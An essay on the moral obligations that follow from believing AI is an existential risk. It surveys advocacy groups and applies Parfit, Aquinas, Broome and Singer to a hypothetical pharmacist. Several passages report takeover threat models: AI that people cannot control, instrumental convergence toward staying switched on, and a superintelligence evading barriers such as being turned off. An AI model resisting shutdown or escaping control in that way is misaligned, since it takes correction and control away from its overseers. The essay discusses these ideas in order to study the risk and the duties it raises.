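# Moral obligations that follow from believing AI is an existential risk

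## The belief, the campaigns and the moral terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Many people, including some who build AI, think that advanced AI poses such a risk. Ruth, a hypothetical pharmacist with no training in computing, has come to think after some months of reading that there is a 10% chance that AI ends humanity within 20 years. Philosophers call the probability she assigns to a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, her credence in it. Campaign groups ask people like Ruth to write to politicians, give money, protest and persuade their friends. Would she do wrong if she ignored them all and carried on as before? This question is about what follows from her belief, so she can consider it without first settling whether 10% is the right number.

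Ruth's number is not unusual. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reprints the post. People who hold such views argue that companies are racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and that nobody knows how to make sure such a system would pursue what people want. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an expert answering a survey expects AI to pass human intelligence across the board in about five years unless something changes its course. The expert thinks humanity could then be more likely than not to end, either suddenly, through a system that people can't control, or gradually, as people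 lose their influence to machines. Sceptics think this is speculation that draws attention away from harms people can already study. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that neglects the danger of drones hitting passenger jets and pays new graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Other critics doubt that more capable systems would develop aims of their own, or expect engineers to catch the failures while the systems are still weak enough to correct.

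### Three beliefs that people run together

Someone who says they believe in AI risk may mean that the danger is real, that people can reduce it, or that they personally can help reduce it. A person can easily hold some of these beliefs without the others. Ruth might be sure of her 10% and also think that no one can lower it, because companies and countries won't stop competing. Or she might think that governments could remove most of the danger by treaty, but that her opinion as a pharmacist won't affect whether they sign one.

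Campaigners argue that people can reduce the danger. The planned *March to Stop Superintelligence*, named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international treaty, because a ban in one country would leave the work going on elsewhere. Its organisers point out that humanity has already backed away from super-large nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous bioweapons. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) argues that the US government could easily stop the race if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts have the know-how and the work needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of very complex machines. Both arguments show what governments could do, but it is much less clear whether they will want to do it. The precedents are also imperfect, since very few companies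 stood to make money from giant warheads.

The belief about Ruth's own part needs separate support, and the campaigns tend to simply assert it. PauseAI's *Take action* tells readers that their actions matter more than they think. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* says that each call, email or letter to a politician makes "a massive difference". Wiblin more carefully claims that each person has a modest effect, while the public as a whole can have an enormous one, probably larger than that of the AI companies. That may well be right, but it is a claim about millions of people, and Ruth still has to work out what her own letter would do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* reports that a volunteer in Tasmania wrote once to a member of parliament and was offered a meeting. This is a single anecdote from an advocate, and getting a meeting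 is still far from securing a treaty.

Ruth also can't tell from the 10% figure how much she can reduce the danger. Suppose that a treaty would cut it from 10% to 4%, a reduction of six percentage points. Her letter would then reduce the danger, on average, by those six points multiplied by however much it raises the probability that governments sign, and that increase could be extremely small.

### What the campaigns ask for

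The groups want different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on advanced AI for over two decades and now calls for an urgent international pause on developing the most capable systems. ControlAI, which began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, ControlAI holds no demonstrations and concentrates on persuading politicians. PauseAI, a network of local volunteer groups founded in 2023 by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, seeks a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

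Stop AI goes furthest, demanding a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more capable than any one human across all domains. It also wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. That would include nearly every chatbot people use today.

Irreplaceable, a new American group, includes existential risk in a broader programme that it sums up as "a say, a stake, a slowdown". *Our Plan* describes a movement that starts from anger about electricity bills, layoffs, data centres and what AI does to children, and aims at binding federal rules by January 1, 2030. A person could join Irreplaceable without sharing Ruth's belief. Giving What We Can encourages people to give to effective charities in general, and AI safety is one of the causes it recommends.

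Many of the requests take only minutes. ControlAI estimates that contacting a lawmaker through its online tools takes one to three minutes. In the United States, its *Mail your Congress Members* lets users enter an address and have the group print and post the letter. ControlAI also promotes MicroCommit, a service that sets users a five-minute task each week. PauseAI describes emails to politicians as "completely overpowered", a gamer's term for something far stronger than the effort it takes would suggest. It also sorts its requests by the time they take: five minutes for sharing posts, an hour for handing out flyers or writing letters, five hours for a protest or a meeting with a politician, and five days a week for people who want to work on strategy. Its regular volunteer posts take two to five hours a week, usually for three months.

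MIRI now lists only two actions, contacting representatives and pledging to march in Washington. The pledge takes a moment and binds nobody until 100,000 people have made it, because the organisers think a small march can send the wrong message. On an older and longer page, *Take Action*, MIRI mainly asked readers to talk to others about the risk and to learn more about it themselves. It also warned them against reasoning that something must be done, this is something, and so this must be done.

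Giving What We Can's *Rapid progress in AI* (2023) presents donations as the practical course for people who want to help without changing careers, and directs them to nonprofits that do research, influence policy or inform the public. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that protest and outreach groups have received far too little money compared with the rest of the field and could put more to use within weeks. Gates founded one such group, and so has both inside knowledge of this work and sympathy for it. PauseAI, Irreplaceable and MIRI also ask for donations. Irreplaceable's other requests were a signature and a walkout on October 20, 2026, which might have cost a worker some pay.

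The requests about careers apply mostly to people who already work in AI or could easily do so. PauseAI asks AI developers not to work towards superintelligence. It also asks most newcomers to alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to consider switching to advocacy, because it thinks they have no time left to become useful researchers. MIRI pointed readers to jobs at eleven other organisations and named fields it thought promising, from policy to computer security. Wiblin calls switching to full-time work on the problem "fantastic" but adds that most people can't do it, which is probably true of Ruth.

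Stop AI is the only one of these groups that asks people to break the law. It practises civil disobedience, which is public, conscientious and usually nonviolent lawbreaking meant to change law or policy. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's approach with that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Stop AI began with a disagreement over lawbreaking. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Stop AI's two founders had been involved in PauseAI, and that Elmore threw them out for wanting to do illegal things. Stop AI has since removed both of them. PauseAI's protesters promise to obey the law and stay nonviolent, and both PauseAI and Stop AI condemn violence. MIRI, ControlAI, Irreplaceable and Giving What We Can make only lawful requests.

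People who protest against AI risk arrest and jail. Police arrested about four people outside Anthropic's headquarters in November 2026, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), and a court had already jailed Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, over a Stop AI blockade of OpenAI's entrance. Holdo (2026) notes in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that she is the first person to receive a jail sentence for protesting against AI. Lawful protest can also involve great hardship, as in the hunger strike Pho (2026) describes in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

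Stop AI answers the worry about arrest by arguing that criminal records don't matter if everyone is dead. It admits that peaceful disobedience may not work but thinks it is worth trying "if we are all going to die". This argument depends heavily on the assumption that everyone will die. Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will not kill everyone within 20 years, so in most of the futures she expects, she would still have a criminal record and might have lost her pharmacist's licence.

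### Obligation, beneficence and the final verdict

Most of these requests are phrased as encouragement or plain imperatives. PauseAI tells its readers "You can do this" and, about the emails, "Do it." An imperative leaves open whether a person who declines has done anything wrong, and a few ordinary terms from moral philosophy help clarify that question.

An obligation, or duty, is an act that is wrong to omit without sufficient reason. If Ruth has promised to drive a neighbour to hospital on Tuesday, she has an obligation to turn up. An act is supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to omit, and the usual example is giving a kidney to a stranger. People who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether a request is obligatory or supererogatory. A campaigner may think everyone owes at least a three-minute email, while Ruth thinks sending one is kind but optional.

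A duty of beneficence is a duty to act for the good of others, as when Ruth pays for a mosquito net for a child she will never meet. It is the most obvious possible basis for a duty to work against extinction, but there are others. An overview on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists five grounds that the philosopher Toby Ord gives for valuing the reduction of existential risk: the future, the present, the past, the virtues of civilisation and humanity's cosmic significance. Protecting people who are alive now is plainly beneficence. Keeping faith with past generations looks more like honouring a debt, and a person might feel obliged to do it without thinking of it as helping anyone.

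Expected value is a way of comparing acts whose results are uncertain. It is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A donation with a 1% chance of saving 200 lives and a 99% chance of achieving nothing has an expected value of two lives saved, so it ranks above a donation that is certain to save one. The method can make a small chance of preventing an enormous loss look very important. By itself, it only ranks acts from better to worse, and concluding that it would be wrong not to do the best act requires a further moral claim.

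Philosophers also distinguish a pro tanto duty, which other considerations can outweigh, from a final verdict on what a person should do, all things considered. Suppose Ruth has promised to meet a friend for lunch and her father falls ill that morning. She should go to her father. Her duty to keep the promise is outweighed but still real, which is why she owes her friend a phone call and an apology. In the same way, Ruth might have a real duty to help reduce the risk from AI and still not have to spend this Saturday handing out flyers, because she has patients, children or a debt to think of.

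The expert in Imagining the Digital Future says that reducing the risk of extinction ought to be an "overriding priority", because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity dies out. "Overriding" means that this priority outweighs every competing consideration. Even if that is true for a government or for humanity as a whole, it does not automatically apply to each person. A city below sea level may be right to put its flood defences before everything else, but it will still want most of its pharmacists to keep doing their jobs.

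## Whether a belief can create an obligation

Ruth's 10% estimate of the risk from AI could be far too high or far too low. What she ought to do may depend on the facts, on her evidence or only on what she believes. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people use "ought" in all three senses and disagree needlessly when they don't distinguish them.

### Three senses of "ought"

The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* sets out Parfit's three senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong if the person knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the person's beliefs about the facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if the person believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.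 "Ought" has the same three senses. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, quotes Parfit's example of someone who meets a poisonous snake and falsely believes that only running away will save her, when only standing still will. She ought to run in the belief-relative sense and to stand still in the fact-relative sense. What she ought to do in the evidence-relative sense depends on her evidence. If she had just walked past a sign explaining how to behave around snakes, she ought to stand still.

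Nobody making a hard decision has all the facts. A case that Frank Jackson published in 1991 suggests that people in this position should not simply choose whatever is most likely to be best, even though that may seem the closest they can get to following the fact-relative ought. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes the case. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which. She should plainly give him A, even though she knows that whichever of B and C is the cure would do him more good. To maximise her chance of picking the best drug, she would have to choose B or C, with an even chance of killing him.

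In a similar case from Parfit, a hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and rescuers who don't know which one must decide where to send the rising floodwater. If they flood one shaft, they have a 50% chance of saving all the miners and an equal chance of killing them all, for an average of 50 survivors. If they flood both, 90 miners survive for certain. They should flood both, though they know a better-informed rescuer would flood only the empty shaft.

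Some philosophers don't accept this. Fred Feldman holds that a doctor in Jill's position ought to give whichever drug is in fact best, and Mason, who disagrees, concedes that the example alone can't refute him. The fact-relative sense is useful in hindsight, but it didn't help Jill when she was writing the prescription. If she later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that B would have been the right one, and do better next time.

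Ruth's position resembles Jill's. Suppose she is choosing between carrying on as before, giving up her job to campaign, and helping a local group one evening a month. If AI turns out to be harmless, she would have done better to stay at home. If it turns out to be deadly and public pressure could have stopped it, she should have done far more. So she can be fairly sure that one evening a month won't turn out to have been the best choice, but it may still be the right one. The comparison is imperfect, since Jill knows that drug A will probably do some good and Ruth has no such knowledge about her evenings. But it shows that Ruth can have a duty to do something about the risk without thinking that AI is likely to kill everyone, and that she doesn't have to live as though it certainly will.

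Kiesewetter points out that these cases also expose a flaw in Parfit's definitions. The rescuers correctly believe that the miners are in one shaft or the other. Given all the facts in a world where that belief is true, they ought to flood the empty shaft. Parfit's formula thus gives the wrong answer when people are unsure, and Ruth's 10% reflects how unsure she is. For her, the evidence-relative ought is better understood as the choice that is best given the probabilities her evidence supports. Mason defends a view of this kind, on which the standard is what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances. She rejects a standard based on people's actual beliefs because those could be crazy.

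### Two neighbours with the same number

Ruth's neighbour Dan also thinks there is a 10% chance that AI ends humanity within 20 years, but he got the number from one alarming video, while Ruth got hers from months of reading, including a fair amount by people who dismiss the risk.

Ruth and Dan have the same duties in the belief-relative sense, other things being equal, because they believe the same thing. They also have the same duties in the fact-relative sense, because the danger from AI is the same for both. Their duties could differ only in the evidence-relative sense, and whether they do depends on which evidence counts. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the evidence that is available from the evidence that is available to a particular person. Nearly everything Ruth read is free online, so in one sense Dan has the same evidence but hasn't looked at it. If that evidence does support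 10%, he ought to do whatever Ruth ought to do, though his estimate matches the evidence only by luck. If only the video counts, a reasonable person in Dan's place would hold no firm view, since people who make alarming videos choose what to include.

The neighbours probably differ most in how easily their beliefs could change. Another video could move Dan's estimate to 60% or to zero, and he might then think it foolish to have given or promised what he did. Ruth has already considered the main objections, so one more is unlikely to change her estimate much. It also seems odd for Dan's duties to depend only on what he has already seen, because he could then avoid heavier ones by never looking at anything else.

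### A mistaken conscience

The 13th-century theologian Thomas Aquinas discussed a version of Dan's problem in *Summa Theologiae* 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6. He thought people always have to follow their conscience, even when it is mistaken, but that following a mistaken conscience only sometimes excuses them.

Other writers had held that a mistaken conscience binds people only in matters that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as picking up a leaf. Aquinas extends the rule to all matters, because people choose things as they judge them to be. A man who does what he judges to be wrong has chosen to do wrong as far as he can tell, even if the act was good. Aquinas compares him to someone who believes that a proconsul's order is the emperor's. If he scorns the order, he scorns the emperor, whoever gave it. Parfit later added a fourth sense of "wrong" that fits this view. An act is wrong in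 this "moral-belief-relative" sense just when the person doing it believes it is wrong.

But people can also do wrong by following a mistaken conscience. Aquinas mentions those who killed the apostles and thought they were serving God. For him, a mistake is no excuse if the person wanted to stay ignorant, or neglected to learn something he had a duty to know. A man who sleeps with another man's wife because he believes it is his duty has no excuse, since he should have known God's law, but he is excused if he mistook her for his own wife without being negligent. Some people therefore seem to do wrong whether or not they follow their conscience, but Aquinas replies that they can avoid this by giving up the mistaken belief.

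Suppose Dan, after his video, feels bound to give a campaign the savings his children will need. If he keeps the money, he acts against his conscience. If he gives it away and the video was unreliable, his sincerity is a poor excuse, because he could have checked in an afternoon. So he should check the video's claims before he decides. The same goes for someone who dismisses the danger after reading one reassuring article. Aquinas, however, limits negligence to things a person has a duty to know, and a pharmacist has a general duty to know about drug interactions but not about AI. People more plausibly acquire a duty to know about AI when they are about to make a large sacrifice because of their view of it, or when they realise that they may be ignoring a danger to everyone.

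### Acting on a belief or giving it up

Aquinas's solution resembles a distinction that the philosopher John Broome drew in 1999. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* introduces it with an example. If you want to poison your wealthy aunt, you ought to use cyanide. You do want to poison her, so it seems to follow that you ought to give her cyanide, which is absurd. Broome avoids this conclusion by applying the "ought" to the whole conditional. You ought to make your wishes and your actions fit together, and you can do that by no longer wanting to kill your aunt.

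The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* applies the distinction to beliefs about duty. On the narrow reading, if Ruth believes that she ought to write to a politician, rationality requires her to intend to write. On the wide reading, rationality requires her either to intend to write or to stop believing that she ought to. Because the wide reading leaves her both options, her belief creates a requirement to intend to write only on the narrow reading. Deriving that requirement from the wide reading would take the further rule that whenever p is true and rationality requires that if p then q, rationality also requires q. Most philosophers in this debate reject that rule.

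In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Ava, an environmental activist, has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend to do it. If people also ought to be rational, then Ava ought to intend to wipe out humanity, simply because she has formed a mad belief. The wide reading avoids this conclusion because she can also meet the requirement by dropping the belief. Anyone who tells Ruth "you believe it, so you have to act" is relying on the narrow reading, which would give Ava a duty as well.

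Defenders of the narrow reading reasonably complain that bad reasoning can satisfy the wide requirement. A person who believes "I ought to write" can meet it by forming an intention to write, which is sensible, but also by reasoning "I don't intend to write, so I suppose I needn't", which is not. Broome and others answer that a separate rule forbids people to base their beliefs on what they happen not to intend. Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, argues that becoming consistent is always rational, but that how a person does so sometimes matters too. Something like this must be right in Ruth's case. She can reasonably stop believing that she ought to write if she learns that nobody reads the letters, but not because writing them is a bore.

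If a person's evidence supports the belief that AI is an existential risk, she can't honestly give up the belief, so she can be consistent only by acting. But her duty to act then comes from the reasons her evidence reveals. Her belief adds only that she would be inconsistent if she did nothing. Broome is cautious even about that in *Reasons and rationality*, because he thinks it is a real question whether people ought to do what rationality requires. He points out that fashion requires men not to wear bell-bottom trousers, but it doesn't automatically follow that they have any reason not to.

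Both readings also start from a belief that one ought to do something, whereas Ruth's 10% estimate is a belief about AI. To get from that estimate to a belief that she ought to act, she needs to believe that people can reduce the danger, that she can contribute, and that it would be wrong of her not to.

### Finding out first

Since so much depends on the evidence, both Ruth and a neighbour who dismisses the danger have a duty to look into it. But the experts disagree. In *Quaestiones quodlibetales III, q. 4*, Aquinas considers students whose theology teachers contradict one another. He says that in matters of faith and morals, following a mistaken teacher is no excuse, and that students shouldn't assent easily where there is doubt. He could send them to Scripture and the Church, but there is no comparable authority on AI.

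The best-known estimates of the risk come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in October 2023 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median researcher put the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% on most versions of the question and at 10% on one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with the effective altruism movement, whose critics think its concern with AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were especially likely to respond, but it also suggests that many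 respondents gave their answers with very little thought. AI Impacts itself treats the numbers as rough estimates.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think a few powerful voices dominate the public debate about AI and play up extreme promises and threats. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether researchers share those priorities. AI Impacts points out that just 4% of those contacted replied, compared with 15% for its own survey. Asking people what worries them is also different from asking them for a probability, since a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

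The newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2050 was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Ruth gives a 10% chance to something far worse, the end of humanity, by about 2046. She may be right, but she should be able to explain why she is so much more worried than the typical expert. Lowering her estimate to 5% would halve the expected value of anything she does about the danger. That could matter if she is thinking of leaving her job, but would hardly matter for an email that takes three minutes to write. A 5% chance is still large enough to avoid the separate problems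 that tiny probabilities raise.

She should also be careful about whom she asks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that at a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken. Most people who go to events about extinction worry about it. If Ruth checked her number against the estimates of a local campaign group's members, she could easily conclude that 10% was complacent.

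Some sceptics' views may deserve less weight. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. Reading the arguments might make them worry more, but their lack of concern may have come first, since people seldom study the vocabulary of a theory they find implausible.

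Ruth can also examine the arguments for herself. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out three common objections premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and find all three unconvincing. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They find little evidence that it does, and a danger can be real even if discussing it is distracting. Another is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and greed, so working on those would be enough. They reply that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to know which failings matter.

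The objection that bears most on Ruth's number is that humanity would have many chances to stop, since it could decline to build superintelligence, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues think that a superintelligence could get around any barrier people put up after building it. Stopping beforehand would require people to recognise the danger and companies to cooperate, and no leading lab joined the six-month pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, where one of the paper's authors works. The reply about barriers also depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, since a system that outthinks people at everything will outwit them almost by definition. That leaves open whether anyone will build such a system soon, and whether weaker ones will give enough warning. Even if all three objections fail, it doesn't follow that the danger is real.

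Ruth also has some reason to distrust her own motives. She might want the danger to be real because it makes her life feel important, or because the people who told her about it have become her friends. She might also want it to be imaginary because she would rather not spend her Saturdays handing out flyers. She can check for bias by asking whether she would have accepted equally thin evidence for the opposite conclusion. Dan would fail this check, since he would have dismissed a single video telling him that AI was safe.

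How much she needs to investigate depends on what she is about to do. Resigning from the pharmacy requires far more research than sending an email that can do little harm. She could also go on reading for years to avoid deciding, and if the danger is real, that delay does harm.

### "If you really believed it, you would act"

Suppose that Ruth looks into all this, still puts the risk at 10%, and does nothing. Sceptics and campaigners may both tell her that if she really believed it, she would act. The sceptic means that nobody truly believes in the danger, while the campaigner hopes to shame her into acting. In a harsher version of the claim, sincere believers would turn to violence. The argument is that anyone who really believes AI may well end humanity would take serious action against it, and Ruth takes none, so she doesn't really believe it.

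The weak point is the claim about what a believer would do, since Ruth could believe her 10% estimate and still not do it. She might doubt that anything she does will help, just as a man with an incurable illness may stop seeing doctors without questioning the diagnosis. Or she might think she could help a little but owes her time to a sick father or to her patients. Her estimate also leaves a 90% chance that AI doesn't end humanity within 20 years, in which case she will need her pension and her children will need their education.

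Ruth might also be weak-willed. Philosophers use the word akrasia for believing that one ought to do something but not intending to do it. Demircioglu gives the example of a smoker who believes he ought to quit but doesn't intend to. Some philosophers have denied that this is possible, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back to Socrates in Plato's *Protagoras*. The encyclopedia also describes a recent view that someone who sees a conflict among her own attitudes, but has no tendency at all to resolve it, doesn't really have all of them. If that is right, Ruth's untroubled inaction shows that she doesn't believe she ought, all things considered, to act, though she could still be sincere about the 10%.

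Inaction is still some evidence of disbelief, and its strength depends on how many sincere believers do nothing. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Ruth is sincere, and that 80% of sincere believers do nothing, as do 99% of everyone else. Seeing Ruth do nothing should then lower the observer's estimate to about 45%. If only 10% of sincere believers did nothing, it should fall to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but the surveys suggest that inaction is common among people who say the risk is substantial. At least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or more, and presumably most of them went back to work on AI. Some may not have believed their own answer, while others may have believed it but thought that they had no duty to stop or that stopping would make no difference.

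A friend could work out which explanation fits Ruth by seeing what she does when one thing changes. If she doubts that letters work, good evidence that they do should lead her to write some. If her father's illness is the reason, she should do more once he recovers. If she is weak-willed, she will probably feel bad about doing nothing and be glad of a reminder. If she has the time, thinks letters would help, and does nothing without regret, her friend can reasonably start to wonder whether she believes the 10% figure.

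## The argument from rescue

Suppose Ruth accepts that the danger is real and that people can reduce it. She still needs a reason to think it would be wrong for her to do nothing. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who was writing about refugees.

### The child in the pond

In 1971 a civil war, a cyclone and constant poverty had left at least nine million people in East Bengal destitute. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, complained that people in rich countries had not given large sums, written to their parliamentary representatives or demonstrated in the streets. He thought this was wrong, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

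1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving away money they would otherwise spend on things like clothes they don't need, which are not of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give the money away, and it is wrong not to.

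Singer supports the second premise with the example of someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. She ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though this will muddy her clothes. He adds that a weaker premise would be enough. It requires people to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even this premise would make much of what people call charity a duty. The stronger premise could require people to work full time at relieving suffering, which critics often treat as a reason to reject it.

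Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away. He thinks the number of other people who could help doesn't matter either, since nobody would excuse a bystander at the pond because other bystanders were doing nothing too. He rejects the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. That would follow only if everyone did give £5, and they don't. So Ruth can't excuse herself by pointing out that millions of other people could write to a politician about AI.

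### Lowering a probability

Ruth can't pull humanity out of a pond. At best she can make extinction slightly less likely, so her version of the argument has to be about risk:

1. Human extinction would be very bad.
2. If a person can lower the probability of something very bad, at a cost that is small compared with the good she can expect to do, she ought to do it.
3. Ruth can lower the probability of extinction by giving money or time to efforts to make AI safer.
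4. The cost to her is comparatively small.
5. So Ruth ought to contribute.

Few people would deny the first premise, though they disagree about how bad extinction would be and why. The second premise goes beyond what the pond example shows. Singer's rescuer can see the child and is nearly certain to save her, but Ruth thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen, and her contribution will probably change nothing if it does.

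Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the argument. Suppose the passer-by can't swim, the pond is deep, and she has a rope that gives her a one in ten chance of reaching the child. It would still be wrong for her to walk on. But if the chance were one in a billion and using the rope would cost her a month's wages, few people would blame her for keeping the money. Whether a cost is comparatively small depends on how much the risk falls, so the third premise needs an estimate of that reduction.

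Almost any probability is enough to oblige Ruth to send an email that takes three minutes, provided the email is more likely to help than to harm. A duty to donate is harder to establish, because money she gives to an AI campaign can't also buy mosquito nets, and Singer counts failing to promote a comparable good as a sacrifice. If the nets would do more good, she has no duty under his principle to fund the campaign instead.

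### What it costs to save a life

The comparison is simplest if it includes only the 8 billion people now alive. Suppose that $1 billion spent on research and campaigning lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%. In expectation, that saves a thousandth of 8 billion lives, or 8 million, at $125 each. If the spending lowers the risk by only one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each.

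*Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the average cost of saving a life between 2022 and 2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for mosquito nets, with its two other recommended programmes in between. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. In a world of 8 billion people, the AI spending would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000, to do as well. It therefore does 40 times better than the charities on the hopeful assumption and 25 times worse on the gloomy one.

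Ruth's 10% affects what she should expect the money to achieve, although it doesn't appear in these sums. A reduction of 0.1 points is a hundredth of her 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks $1 billion would remove the same share of it should expect a reduction of 0.01 points, at a cost of $1,250 a life. That is still well below GiveWell's figures. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, the cost is $12,500 a life and the nets are a better buy. A person can therefore be much less worried than Ruth and still reach her conclusion, if $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk.

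Nobody has measured that share, and informed guesses differ enormously. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, which uses figures from 2017, supposed that $100 billion might lower the total risk over the next century by one percentage point. With 10 billion people alive, that comes to $1,000 a life. Greg Lewis had made a more detailed estimate of about $300,000 a life, partly because he put the risk of extinction over the century at only 1%. 80,000 Hours thought he was too cautious and said the next $1 billion might save lives for under $100 each, less than 1/3,000 of his figure.

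80,000 Hours also admitted that comparing its estimate with GiveWell's was in one sense unfair, because its own was closer to an informed guess. Many good studies have found that nets save lives, whereas no study can compare worlds with and without a campaign against superintelligence. Ruth might reasonably prefer the nets for that reason. But even if the hopeful guess were 40 times too high, the money would still save as many lives as it would if she gave it to the nets charity.

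Other adjustments matter less. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who lose more years of life than the average victim of extinction would. But if Ruth is right about AI, a child saved by a net has about a 10% chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway.

### Contributions that do harm

These calculations assume that the money can't make things worse, but it could. A pause that binds only the most careful companies might let reckless ones take the lead. Warnings that a technology is powerful enough to kill everyone might persuade a government to try to build it first.

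Safety work on other dangers has the same problem. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the example of asteroids. Full protection would require a way to deflect large ones, but some of the people most worried about extinction oppose research into deflection. Miners and armies would probably use the technology too, and might be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

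Suppose there is a 60% chance that the $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. In expectation, it then saves 4.8 million lives and causes 3.2 million deaths, a net gain of 1.6 million lives. That is a fifth of the original 8 million, so the cost per life saved rises from $125 to $625. To match the charity, the possible reduction would have to be 0.0125 points instead of 0.0025. A 40% chance of having no effect would matter far less, because three-fifths of the value would remain.

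If the chance of harm reaches 50%, Ruth's donation has an expected value of zero, and above that she ought to keep the money. Higher stakes don't change this, because they increase the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. Before she gives, she should ask the campaigners how their work might backfire, and be wary of any who have never thought about it.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

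People who think reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important usually count future generations as well. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom points out that advanced technology could sustain a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and that each year of delay in developing it prevents some of those lives. But he concludes that utilitarians, who think people ought to maximise total well-being, should care more about making the technology safe than about getting it quickly.

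In 2013 Bostrom gave what he called a conservative estimate of how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, or 10 million billion. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. On the same assumption, spending $1 billion to lower the risk by one in a million would save lives at an expected cost of 10 cents each, compared with $125,000 each if only people alive today are counted. Other estimates are larger. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider a future in which people settle the Milky Way and 10³⁶ of them eventually live.

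Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such figures are far too high. He accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives make the world better and that people should maximise expected value, and objects only to how the figures are calculated.

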